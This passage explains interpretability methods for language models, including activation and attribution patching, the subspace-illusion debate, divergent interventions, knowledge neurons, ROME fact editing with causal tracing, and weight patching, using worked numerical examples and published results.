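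Redundancy within a block is also a bigger problem when you ablate individual neurons than when you ablate the whole block, because ablating the block removes all the neurons in it that carry a feature. Later blocks can compensate in either case, as the Hydra effect shows for whole layers. There is less direct evidence about neurons, because the studies of self-repair ablated heads and layers.

Replacing a whole component changes more of the residual stream at once, so it can introduce more misleading or conflicting information. A neuron that is nearly inactive on most texts has a mean activation close to zero, so zero and mean ablation have almost the same effect on it.

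Because there are so many neurons, researchers usually estimate their effects by attribution patching, the slope-based method described earlier. For y = A + B + 2AB, the slope with respect to A is 1 + 2B, which is 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. Since A changes by 1, these estimates exactly match the noising score, which includes the interaction, and the denoising score, which excludes it. The estimate is wrong when the output curves as one activation changes. If y = A² and A falls from 1 to 0, the true effect is 1, but the estimate is 2 with the slope at A = 1 and 0 with the slope at A = 0. Li and Janson warn that averaging slopes over many inputs doesn't solve this problem.

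Attribution patching should generally be more accurate for one neuron than for a whole block, because the error from curvature shrinks faster than the effect as the change gets smaller. But the interaction with the bypass shrinks only in proportion to the effect, so a neuron's score, though easier to approximate, is no less dependent on the rest of the network.

Researchers can also search for good combinations without testing them all. Li and Janson's method runs the model with many links partly ablated and learns how likely each link is to belong in the circuit, for all links at once. With counterfactual ablation, it found a circuit of 385 links for the sentences with two names, 52% fewer than in the smallest comparable circuit from ACDC, an older method that considers links one at a time. Such a search can account for some interactions, but it doesn't guarantee the best circuit.

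### What a patching score supports

A patching score measures the effect of replacing a component's output on one input with its output on another, averaged over a stated set of prompts. For example, replacing head 9.9's output with its output from the same sentence with different names lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference by 0.29 on average. This result holds even if other heads compensate for the change, but it doesn't measure the head's importance in general.

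Patching results depend on how the original and altered prompts differ. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26 under noising, including head 5.5, which ranks second when every name changes. An average can also hide large differences between sentences. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across sentences was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

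To find out what a component responds to, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing one narrow property of the prompt. To check a proposed circuit, they recommend using a wide range of corrupted prompts that together change every property the circuit is supposed to use. Activations from these prompts are patched in everywhere outside the circuit, to test whether the model still shows the behaviour.

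## Does a successful intervention show that the model uses what was changed?

An edit can succeed by triggering a computation that the model never performs on ordinary text, or by changing a place that has no special role in the behaviour. Yet researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that the model uses the neuron, direction or component they changed.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how patching along a direction can succeed in a component that doesn't contribute to the answer. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. Coordinate 1 is 1 for one answer and −1 for the other, but no later component reads it. Changing coordinate 2 would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input.

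Suppose a researcher patches along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, from a run with the state (1, 0) into a run with the state (−1, 0):

1. The two states measure 1/√2 and −1/√2 along v, a difference of √2.
2. The patch therefore adds √2 times v, or (1, 1), to the state (−1, 0).
3. The new state is (0, 1).

Coordinate 2 now has a value it never takes naturally, and the output changes. If the researcher copies the whole vector instead, the state becomes (1, 0), coordinate 2 stays at 0, and the output doesn't change. The patch along v works because v combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the answer but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant one, which could affect the output but doesn't vary naturally.

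The hidden layer of an MLP block has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so its output matrix must map at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer to zero.

We can test for this illusion by splitting the direction into the part that the output matrix maps to zero and the part that it passes on, then patching along the second part alone. If the model really uses the direction, this patch should keep most of the original effect. In the example, the second part is coordinate 2, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch does nothing.

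Makelov and colleagues applied the test to the sentences about Mary and John, where GPT-2 small uses the order of the two names to find the right one. They used DAS to train one direction for this order in the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP block and another in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP block contributes little to the task. The table shows the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

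| Patch | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction fails the test, and copying the MLP's whole hidden vector even helps the model slightly. The direction in the stream passes. Each direction in the stream is read by some later component, so the researchers counted only what the queries of the three name mover heads can read.

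They found other evidence for the stream direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The S-inhibition heads, which are known to carry this information, write to it. So earlier components produce the signal and later ones use it.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because everything computed earlier at a token position has to pass through it. They expect to find illusory directions in any MLP block between two components that communicate through the stream. When they replaced the MLP weights with random matrices, they found a direction with a stronger effect, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block has learned.

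Another possible explanation is that the block contains two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it is unlikely to be true of every such block.

### Is it really an illusion?

Several of DAS's developers disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these directions are simply a feature of distributed representations, and that the test can reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues themselves consider genuine.

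Their counterexample is a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x), and its output is twice coordinate 2 plus coordinate 3, which equals x. Coordinate 3 carries the signal, and patching it from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the part of coordinate 3's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch along that part alone, the output rises only to 1.8, so the genuine direction seems to lose 80% of its effect.

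This result depends on the length of the vector. If one rescales (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is exactly 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the genuine direction look worse, but here it makes the direction pass. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output, so both candidates have the same readable part after rescaling. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one only 20%. Either way, the test can't identify the illusory direction in this network, which supports the general complaint that the test is unreliable.

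Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing any answer, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with this effect would be enough to change the answer.

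In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only carry over the other fact's answer, and they say researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used different names, places and sentence templates for training and testing.

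The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 represents the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching in the residual stream changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases, compared with 4% in the MLP block. The groups mainly dispute whether the MLP result was ever a success that could mislead anyone.

### Activations outside the natural range

The state (0, 1) in the first example never occurs without an intervention. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent and show that common intervention methods often produce them.

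Copying a single coordinate from one natural state into another can produce a state outside the natural region. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that some coordinate patches will leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

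They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. They computed the distance between edited and natural activations, and used the distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline. The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods they tried: adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and a variant of DAS.

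Divergence is harmless for many claims if it doesn't affect later layers. For example, if those layers depend only on a variable's sign, changing it from 3 to 0.5 has no effect, even if 0.5 never occurs naturally in that context. Divergence is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit.

Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs and three hidden units, in which the network chooses class A if any unit is active. One of the units computes

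ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. This unit is 0 on all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two inactive. The network then outputs A, but through a unit it never uses for A. Adding the same vector to (0, 0, 1, 1) also gives A, this time through a unit that the network normally uses for A. You can't tell the two cases apart from the output alone.

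A divergent state can also produce the intended behavior in one context but not in another. In an extended version of the example, the same edit produces class A for some values of a context variable and an unrelated class C for others.

### Can researchers prevent or detect this?

Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a penalty when they train the alignment. For each edited activation ĥ, they find natural activations in which the variables have the values that the edit is meant to produce, and average them to get a target h*. The penalty is

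½|ĥ − h*|² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty applied only to the relevant directions cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. This version also helped the learned directions work on classes they hadn't been trained on. But the researchers say that smaller divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway.

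Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that distance from natural activations can be a misleading warning sign. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off after an edit showed whether the edit's success depended on them.

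Liu and Chen then tested how well various measures identify these false successes. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a false success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. They suggest that a small edit can change the answer through a hidden pathway, while changing it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger edit.

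Their alternative looks at what happens after the edit. They rerun the model while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then compute

(margin before limiting − margin after limiting) / typical natural margin

where the margin is the logit difference in favour of the chosen answer. They count a negative result as 0. In an invented case, if limiting the neurons reduces the margin from 4 to 1 and the typical margin is 3, the score is 1. The edit's success then depends heavily on neurons outside their natural range.

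This measure scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but the researchers had designed those pathways so that it could detect them. In a harder test, where each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. More elaborate versions of the measure that check combinations did better in some models, but not reliably.

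Trained interventions are more likely to work through hidden pathways. Even when visible pathways were present, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on hidden ones. On subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2 small, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share on the "he" or "she" task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, but the success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. Liu and Chen haven't tested the penalty on larger models.

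Planted pathways don't show how often such problems arise in ordinary models. When Liu and Chen applied their measure to unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. They found more such cases in Qwen2.5-7B when they stopped DAS from using the main direction it had found before, including 49 of the 154 remaining successes on subject-verb agreement. The low rate with standard methods is reassuring for simple tasks, but the check caught at most 2.6% of false successes in the harder planted cases, so it could have missed similar ones in unmodified models.

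### Editing random attention heads

Even an edit that stays within the natural range may not show where a behaviour comes from. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They followed an earlier method that trains a classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. To each selected head's output, the method adds the difference between that head's average outputs for true and false answers.

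This simple edit worked much better on the selected heads than on random sets of 16. The researchers measured success as truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so that a model couldn't score well by giving empty answers. The result doesn't establish that truthfulness is located in the selected heads, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to construct the edits. Heads with low accuracy may do worse because their edits are poor.

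Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. If o contains the outputs of all heads in a layer and W is their output matrix, the edit adds

(a·o)Wb

to the residual stream. Training adjusts a and b to make true answers more likely than false ones, and b is zero for every head outside the chosen set.

At the 16 selected heads, these edits worked about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of all the heads. But they often worked just as well at random sets of 16, including the sets where the simple edit had usually done nothing. Wang and Veitch then trained edits for 24 random heads, one at a time. For five of these heads, editing that head alone matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had a particularly accurate classifier.

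The edits write only through the chosen heads, but their strength a·o can depend on every head in the same layer, so some of the information may come from heads that weren't chosen. The experiment also covers only one model and one behaviour. Still, it shows that the success of a trained edit doesn't distinguish a location chosen for its supposed role from one chosen at random. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some special connection to truthfulness that doesn't show in the generated answers.

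### Several explanations for one network

Even if researchers avoid all these problems and find an algorithm that matches the network under every intervention they try, another algorithm may match it equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to test every candidate explanation.

One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this. For example, one can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Méloux and colleagues found that:

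- several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly;
- a single circuit could have several valid interpretations;
- two different algorithms both matched the network perfectly under intervention;
- each of these algorithms matched it at several different places.

XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so it offers few ways to tell rival explanations apart. Larger tasks allow more varied tests, but they also have far more possible explanations, too many to check. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the aim is only to predict or control the network.

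The problem becomes much worse if researchers can connect the algorithm to the network in any way they like. To test an algorithm, they need an alignment map, which translates activations into the values of the algorithm's variables. DAS uses a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently powerful map can match any network to any algorithm. If the activations still identify the input, for instance, a complicated enough map could compute the value of any variable from them, and the researcher could then attribute that computation to the network even if the network never performs it.

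One response is to allow only linear maps, as most studies do. This prevents the map from performing complicated computations of its own, but it assumes that the network represents the variables linearly, so the map could miss a variable that the network stores along a curve. Sutter and colleagues argue that without the restriction, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in return for a better match.

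Before this proof appeared, Wu and colleagues had called for tests on new examples, which are a partial answer to it. A map that has only memorised its training pairs should fail on new ones. Grant and colleagues used a stricter test, learning directions on one group of classes and trying them on another. Divergence during training explained 73% of the variation in how well the directions transferred.

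But an intervention can generalise without showing that the model uses what was changed. The MLP direction found by Makelov and colleagues kept its partial effect on sentences with new names and wording. The two algorithms for XOR both matched the network on every possible input.

### Which problems affect which units?

Learned directions are vulnerable to all of these problems, because training can search infinitely many directions for one that makes the intervention succeed. Single neurons offer fewer choices, but they can have these problems too. Suppose two neurons in an MLP block always have the same value x, and their outgoing weights are 1 and −1, so their contributions to the output cancel. Copying one neuron from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = −1 changes the output by 2, whereas copying the whole block changes nothing. This is the example with the disconnected and dormant coordinates,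 rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled.

The difference is that the neuron formed during training and wasn't built for the experiment. The two neurons do write opposite signals, but we can't tell what the block contributes from either one alone. An intervention can also push neurons outside their natural range, especially at doses as strong as the one that switched Qwen3-4B to Chinese.

A whole vector copied from another run is a natural state of that component, so it can't contain an unnatural combination of coordinates. A trained edit to a whole vector can contain one, because training can produce whatever values give the desired output. A copied vector can still conflict with the rest of the network and produce the interaction effects described earlier, and copying it changes every variable it carries.

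Neurons, directions and whole vectors can all have several explanations. The freedom to choose a map matters most for whole vectors, because a flexible map can use everything in the vector but only one number from a single neuron.

### What evidence does each kind of claim need?

A claim that an edit controls behaviour needs the least evidence about mechanism. The edit has to work on new inputs, do better than equally strong edits in other directions, and leave unrelated behaviour intact. It can use a hidden pathway and still meet these requirements, but it may then behave differently in a new context, so researchers should test it in a wide range of contexts.

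To claim that a behaviour depends on a particular location, researchers need to compare that location with others. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit alone doesn't show that editing at the chosen location was necessary, that it was the best option, or that success depends on how strongly the behaviour was localised. Researchers should therefore train equally flexible edits at random locations. They should also ablate the proposed location and check whether the behaviour suffers, though self-repair can hide the damage.

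To claim that a direction represents a concept the model uses, researchers have to show that the direction varies with the concept in ordinary runs and that later components read that variation. The residual stream direction for the order of the names meets this standard better than most, because Makelov and colleagues identified heads that write to it and heads that read from it. An edit within the direction's natural range adds to this evidence, and ideally researchers also check that later activity stays natural.

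To claim that a network uses a particular algorithm, researchers need all of this evidence and a comparison with rival algorithms. They should decide in advance how flexible the map between the network and an algorithm may be, and allow the same flexibility for each rival. They should then test the algorithms on new inputs and interventions for which they predict different outputs. If two algorithms still fit equally well, researchers can't tell from these experiments which one the network uses.

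## Does knowing where a fact is processed tell one where to edit it?

Most of the interventions described so far last for a single run. Correcting a fact permanently requires changing the weights, and an obvious plan is to find where the model processes the fact and change the weights there. Researchers have tried this with a few MLP neurons and with the output of a whole MLP block.

Both methods treat the MLP block as a memory. The "key" is the activations of the block's neurons at a token, and the "value" is the output that the block's second matrix computes from those activations. These keys and values are unrelated to those of attention heads. Changing the second matrix can make the same key produce a different value.

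### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. For a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they did the following:

1. Write several prompts that express the fact in different words.
2. For each prompt, score each neuron's effect on the right answer's probability with integrated gradients, the method Arora and colleagues also used, but starting from an activation of zero.
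3. Keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
4. Of these, keep only the ones that most of the prompts have in common.

The last step should remove neurons that respond to a particular wording. It left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

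Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. These changes are relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the right answer may still be the most likely one.

To replace a fact, Dai and colleagues changed each neuron's vector of outgoing weights w to

w′ = w − t + 8t′

where t and t′ are the model's own vectors for the old and new answers. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer came first in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the new one.

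This control is weaker than it looks because rewriting an inactive neuron's outgoing weights does nothing, and the search tends to select active neurons by multiplying the slope by the activation. The edit also pushes the output towards the new answer whatever the neuron did before. Equally active neurons from the same layers would have made a fairer comparison.

### Do these neurons hold facts?

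Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. Using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses", they found one neuron in BERT for singular determiners and another for plural ones. The search identified the plural neuron for every pair with "these" or "those". By the usual measures, grammar was as localised as facts and was found in the same layers.

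Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words such as "both" and "several" that weren't used in the search. But it also affected "scattered", which can describe a singular noun (as in "scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons track which words tend to occur together, and that this isn't knowledge of grammar or facts.

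These edits also rarely changed the model's choice. In the test with the largest reported drop, BERT preferred the grammatical form in 100% of cases before the edit and 94.8% after it. For facts, the paper cites an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge localization: Mission not accomplished?*, found that the neurons identified for a fact can differ depending on how the fact is phrased. Editing the neurons identified for one phrasing may therefore miss those identified for another.

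### Tracing a fact to an MLP block

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed what a whole MLP block writes. They chose the block by causal tracing, a form of denoising that works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
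2. Add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which lowers the probability to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved output of the MLP blocks at one token, usually over several neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the amount of probability that returns.

On average, restoring the early and middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token had a large effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks retrieve the fact and that attention heads later copy it to the end of the prompt. Niu and colleagues repeated the tracing and found that many facts, as well as grammar, didn't follow this pattern.

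### Writing a new fact into one matrix

The editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second matrix W of the chosen block. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different architecture, describes three steps:

1. Record the key k\* at the subject's last token.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v\* that would make the model give the new answer if the block wrote it there.
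3. Add a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*.

A matrix that does this exactly is

Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ / (u·k\*)

where u can be any vector for which u·k\* isn't zero. Such a matrix has rank one, meaning that it is the product of one column and one row. The edit moves the value for any other key k by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (u·k) / (u·k\*)

For example, let W be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The key k\* is (2, 1), so the old value is also (2, 1), and the new value should be (2, 6). The difference is (0, 5). The simplest choice is u = k\*, which gives a Δ with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). The edited matrix turns (2, 1) into (2, 6). It doesn't change the output for the key (1, −2), because that key is at right angles to (2, 1). But it turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), which damages another fact.

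If keys like (1, 0) are common, u = (0, 1) is a better choice. The edited matrix still turns (2, 1) into (2, 6) and now leaves (1, 0) unchanged, but it turns the rarer key (1, −2) into (1, −12). ROME chooses u using statistics on the keys of many other subjects. If C is the average of kkᵀ over those keys, then u = C⁻¹k\* gives the smallest average squared disturbance.

Within one layer, the knowledge-neuron edit is also a rank-one change to the same matrix. Its u is 1 for the chosen neurons and 0 for all others, so it adds 8t′ − t to the outgoing weights of each chosen neuron. ROME can change the outgoing weights of every neuron in the block, and it uses optimisation to find the value it writes. Niu and colleagues report that ROME succeeded on 96% to 100% of edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Optimisation may explain much of ROME's advantage, as it did in the earlier comparisons of steering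 methods, so the result doesn't show that a whole block is a better target than a set of neurons. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that editing selected neurons disturbs other facts less than editing a whole layer.

A rank-one change also leaves a trace in the weights, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify the edited layer.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

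Meng and colleagues tried ROME at various layers and tokens. It worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, roughly the same place they had identified by tracing. They took this as confirmation that the MLP blocks in those layers store facts. But they compared averages over many facts, and editing a layer can work well on average for reasons unrelated to where a particular fact is stored.

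Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already completed correctly. They traced each fact and edited it at nine different layers, then scored each edit by

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.875.

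Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits at a layer generally worked no better for facts with stronger tracing effects there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the edit-success score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and related methods normally edit, yet edits within that range still worked.

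Hase and colleagues found that tracing explained little of the variation in editing success, whether they measured success by the rewrite score, on reworded prompts or on prompts about similar subjects. The rewrite score alone would be weak evidence, because its average was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The finding also held for a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods.

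They then made the editing task more like tracing. In some versions they erased or strengthened the existing fact instead of replacing it. In the closest version, they trained the model to give the right answer even when the subject's vectors were noisy, as they are in tracing. Here tracing explained an extra 3% of the variation in editing success, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. Even then, it was better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

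Some researchers already skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to edit moral judgements in GPT-2 XL at an editing toolkit's default layer.

### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Tracing finds where information about a fact passes during a normal run. An edit only has to add something strong enough to override that information, and it can often do so at a different place in the network.

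Suppose a model completes "Paris is located in" with "France", which leads "Italy" by 4 logits. The MLP block in layer 5 supplies the whole lead, and the block in layer 12 contributes nothing about countries. After noise is added, restoring layer 5 therefore brings back the full lead, while restoring layer 12 brings back none of it. If a researcher then edits layer 12 so that the key for Paris adds 6 to the "Italy" logit, "Italy" wins by 2. The edit succeeds even though layer 12 had no tracing effect and layer 5 still adds 4 to the lead of "France".

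Hase and colleagues suggest one such explanation, that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to. They find this puzzling because each layer depends on the right input from earlier ones, so layers can't simply trade places. The explanation fits Wang and Veitch's finding that trained edits at random attention heads often worked as well as edits at selected ones.

However, an edit works only if the key at the chosen layer distinguishes the subject from others and later components can use the new value. The second condition probably explains why ROME failed at the last layer of GPT-J. ROME writes the new value at the subject's last token, and no attention head remains after the final layer to carry it to the end of the prompt.

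### What a successful edit can leave wrong

An edit that changes one of a model's answers doesn't necessarily change anything that follows from that answer. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". In another example, the edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. ROME scored much lower on two new sets of tests, for reversed statements and synonyms, than on the edited statements.

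An edited model's failure to reverse a statement doesn't prove that the edit is superficial, because the original model may also have stored the two directions separately. The failure with "tooth pain" is harder to explain this way. Yao and colleagues, whom Niu and colleagues cite, tested whether models also update other facts that follow from an edit. If an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about where that person studied should also change from Dublin to Boston. Editing methods succeeded on about 50% of such questions, compared with about 90% of simple rewordings.

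Edits can also change too much. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning always produced the new answer but made the model wrong on nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects. ROME did much better, but its update formula can't be perfectly selective because similar subjects tend to have overlapping keys, so changing the value for one changes the values for others. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that edits aimed at particular facts can also weaken a model's general abilities.

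Small disturbances add up over many edits. If each edit shifts an unrelated value by 1% of its length in a random direction, the total shift is about 10% after 100 edits and as large as the value itself after 10,000. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that repeated editing leads to forgetting, first gradual and then catastrophic.

AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by restricting each update to directions that existing keys barely use. In the example with the 2 by 2 matrix, u = (0, 1) protected the key (1, 0) in this way, but it did not protect (1, −2), and no nonzero u could have protected both. The more knowledge a researcher wants to preserve, the fewer directions remain for new edits.

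### Which weights carry a capability?

Activation patching can make a component look important when it only passes on what earlier components computed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore transplanted weights instead of activations in *Weight Patching*. They used two models of the same design, a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. They copied the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the trained model into the base model and kept the input the same.

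To judge the result, they first found a direction in the residual stream for an instruction, such as writing only in capital letters, by comparing prompts with and without it. If F is the similarity between the stream and this direction, a component's score is

(F of base model with transplant − F of base model) / (F of trained model − F of base model)

If F is 0.2 in the base model and 0.8 in the trained one, a transplant that raises it to 0.35 scores 0.25.

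In Llama 3.2 3B, on the capital-letters task, activation patching identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly identified neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but transplanting their weights into the base model restored little of it. Transplanting the early neurons restored much more. When the researchers traced the heads' inputs, they found many of the same neurons. This suggests that training changed the early neurons and that the heads gather and pass on those neurons' signals.

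Sun and colleagues also ranked neurons by their incoming or outgoing weights alone, and the incoming weights gave results much closer to those of the full ranking. In this case, training seems to have changed mainly when neurons respond, whereas ROME and the knowledge-neuron edit change what neurons contribute to the layer's output.

Weight patching finds only differences between two models, so a component that is essential but has the same weights in both scores zero. The method also needs a direction that reliably represents the behaviour, and Sun and colleagues found good enough directions for only six of the tasks in their benchmark. They studied instructions rather than facts, so we can't tell from their results whether weight patching would choose better layers for ROME.

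### When has localisation helped?

Localisation has helped to show roughly where to edit. Tracing drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But tracing an individual fact has been almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. Niu and colleagues accept this result but disagree that it shows better understanding may not improve editing. They think edits fail because they change only MLP weights, when recall also depends on attention.

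Weight patching has had more practical success. When Sun and colleagues transplanted only the top 5% of components, those chosen by weight patching restored more instruction-following than those chosen by activation patching. They also used weight-patching scores to merge models with different skills, giving each model more influence over the components where its training mattered most. A merger of a coding model and an instruction-following model averaged 37.8 over six benchmarks, compared with 34.1 for simply averaging the weights and 34.5 for the best competing method. Their merging method had the best average for three of four combinations, but was slightly behind another method for coding and mathematics models.

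The location of an edit should matter more for removing a fact than for replacing it, because a replacement can work from any place that overrides the old answer, while a removal is incomplete if any usable copy remains. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) reports that models can retrieve a fact by several alternative routes, so finding one route may not be enough to remove the fact.

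In a promising early test of removal, Dai and colleagues tried to erase facts about birthplaces from BERT by setting the outgoing weights of 20 neurons to zero. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the answer, roughly doubled for birthplaces and rose by only 1.1% for other relations. But the perplexity for birthplaces was already 1,450 before the edit, which means the predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between 1,450 equally likely words, so there was little knowledge to erase.

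Later work is less encouraging. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does localization inform unlearning?*, restricted updates to the region known to hold the target knowledge, but this didn't always improve the balance between forgetting that knowledge and keeping everything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that methods like ROME are only a partial substitute for methods designed to remove knowledge. When Hase and colleagues erased facts, they measured whether the old answer became less probable, but that can happen whether the fact was removed or overridden. Telling these apart requires checking whether the old fact comes back when the question is reworded, when the model is asked about the fact's consequences, or after a little further training.
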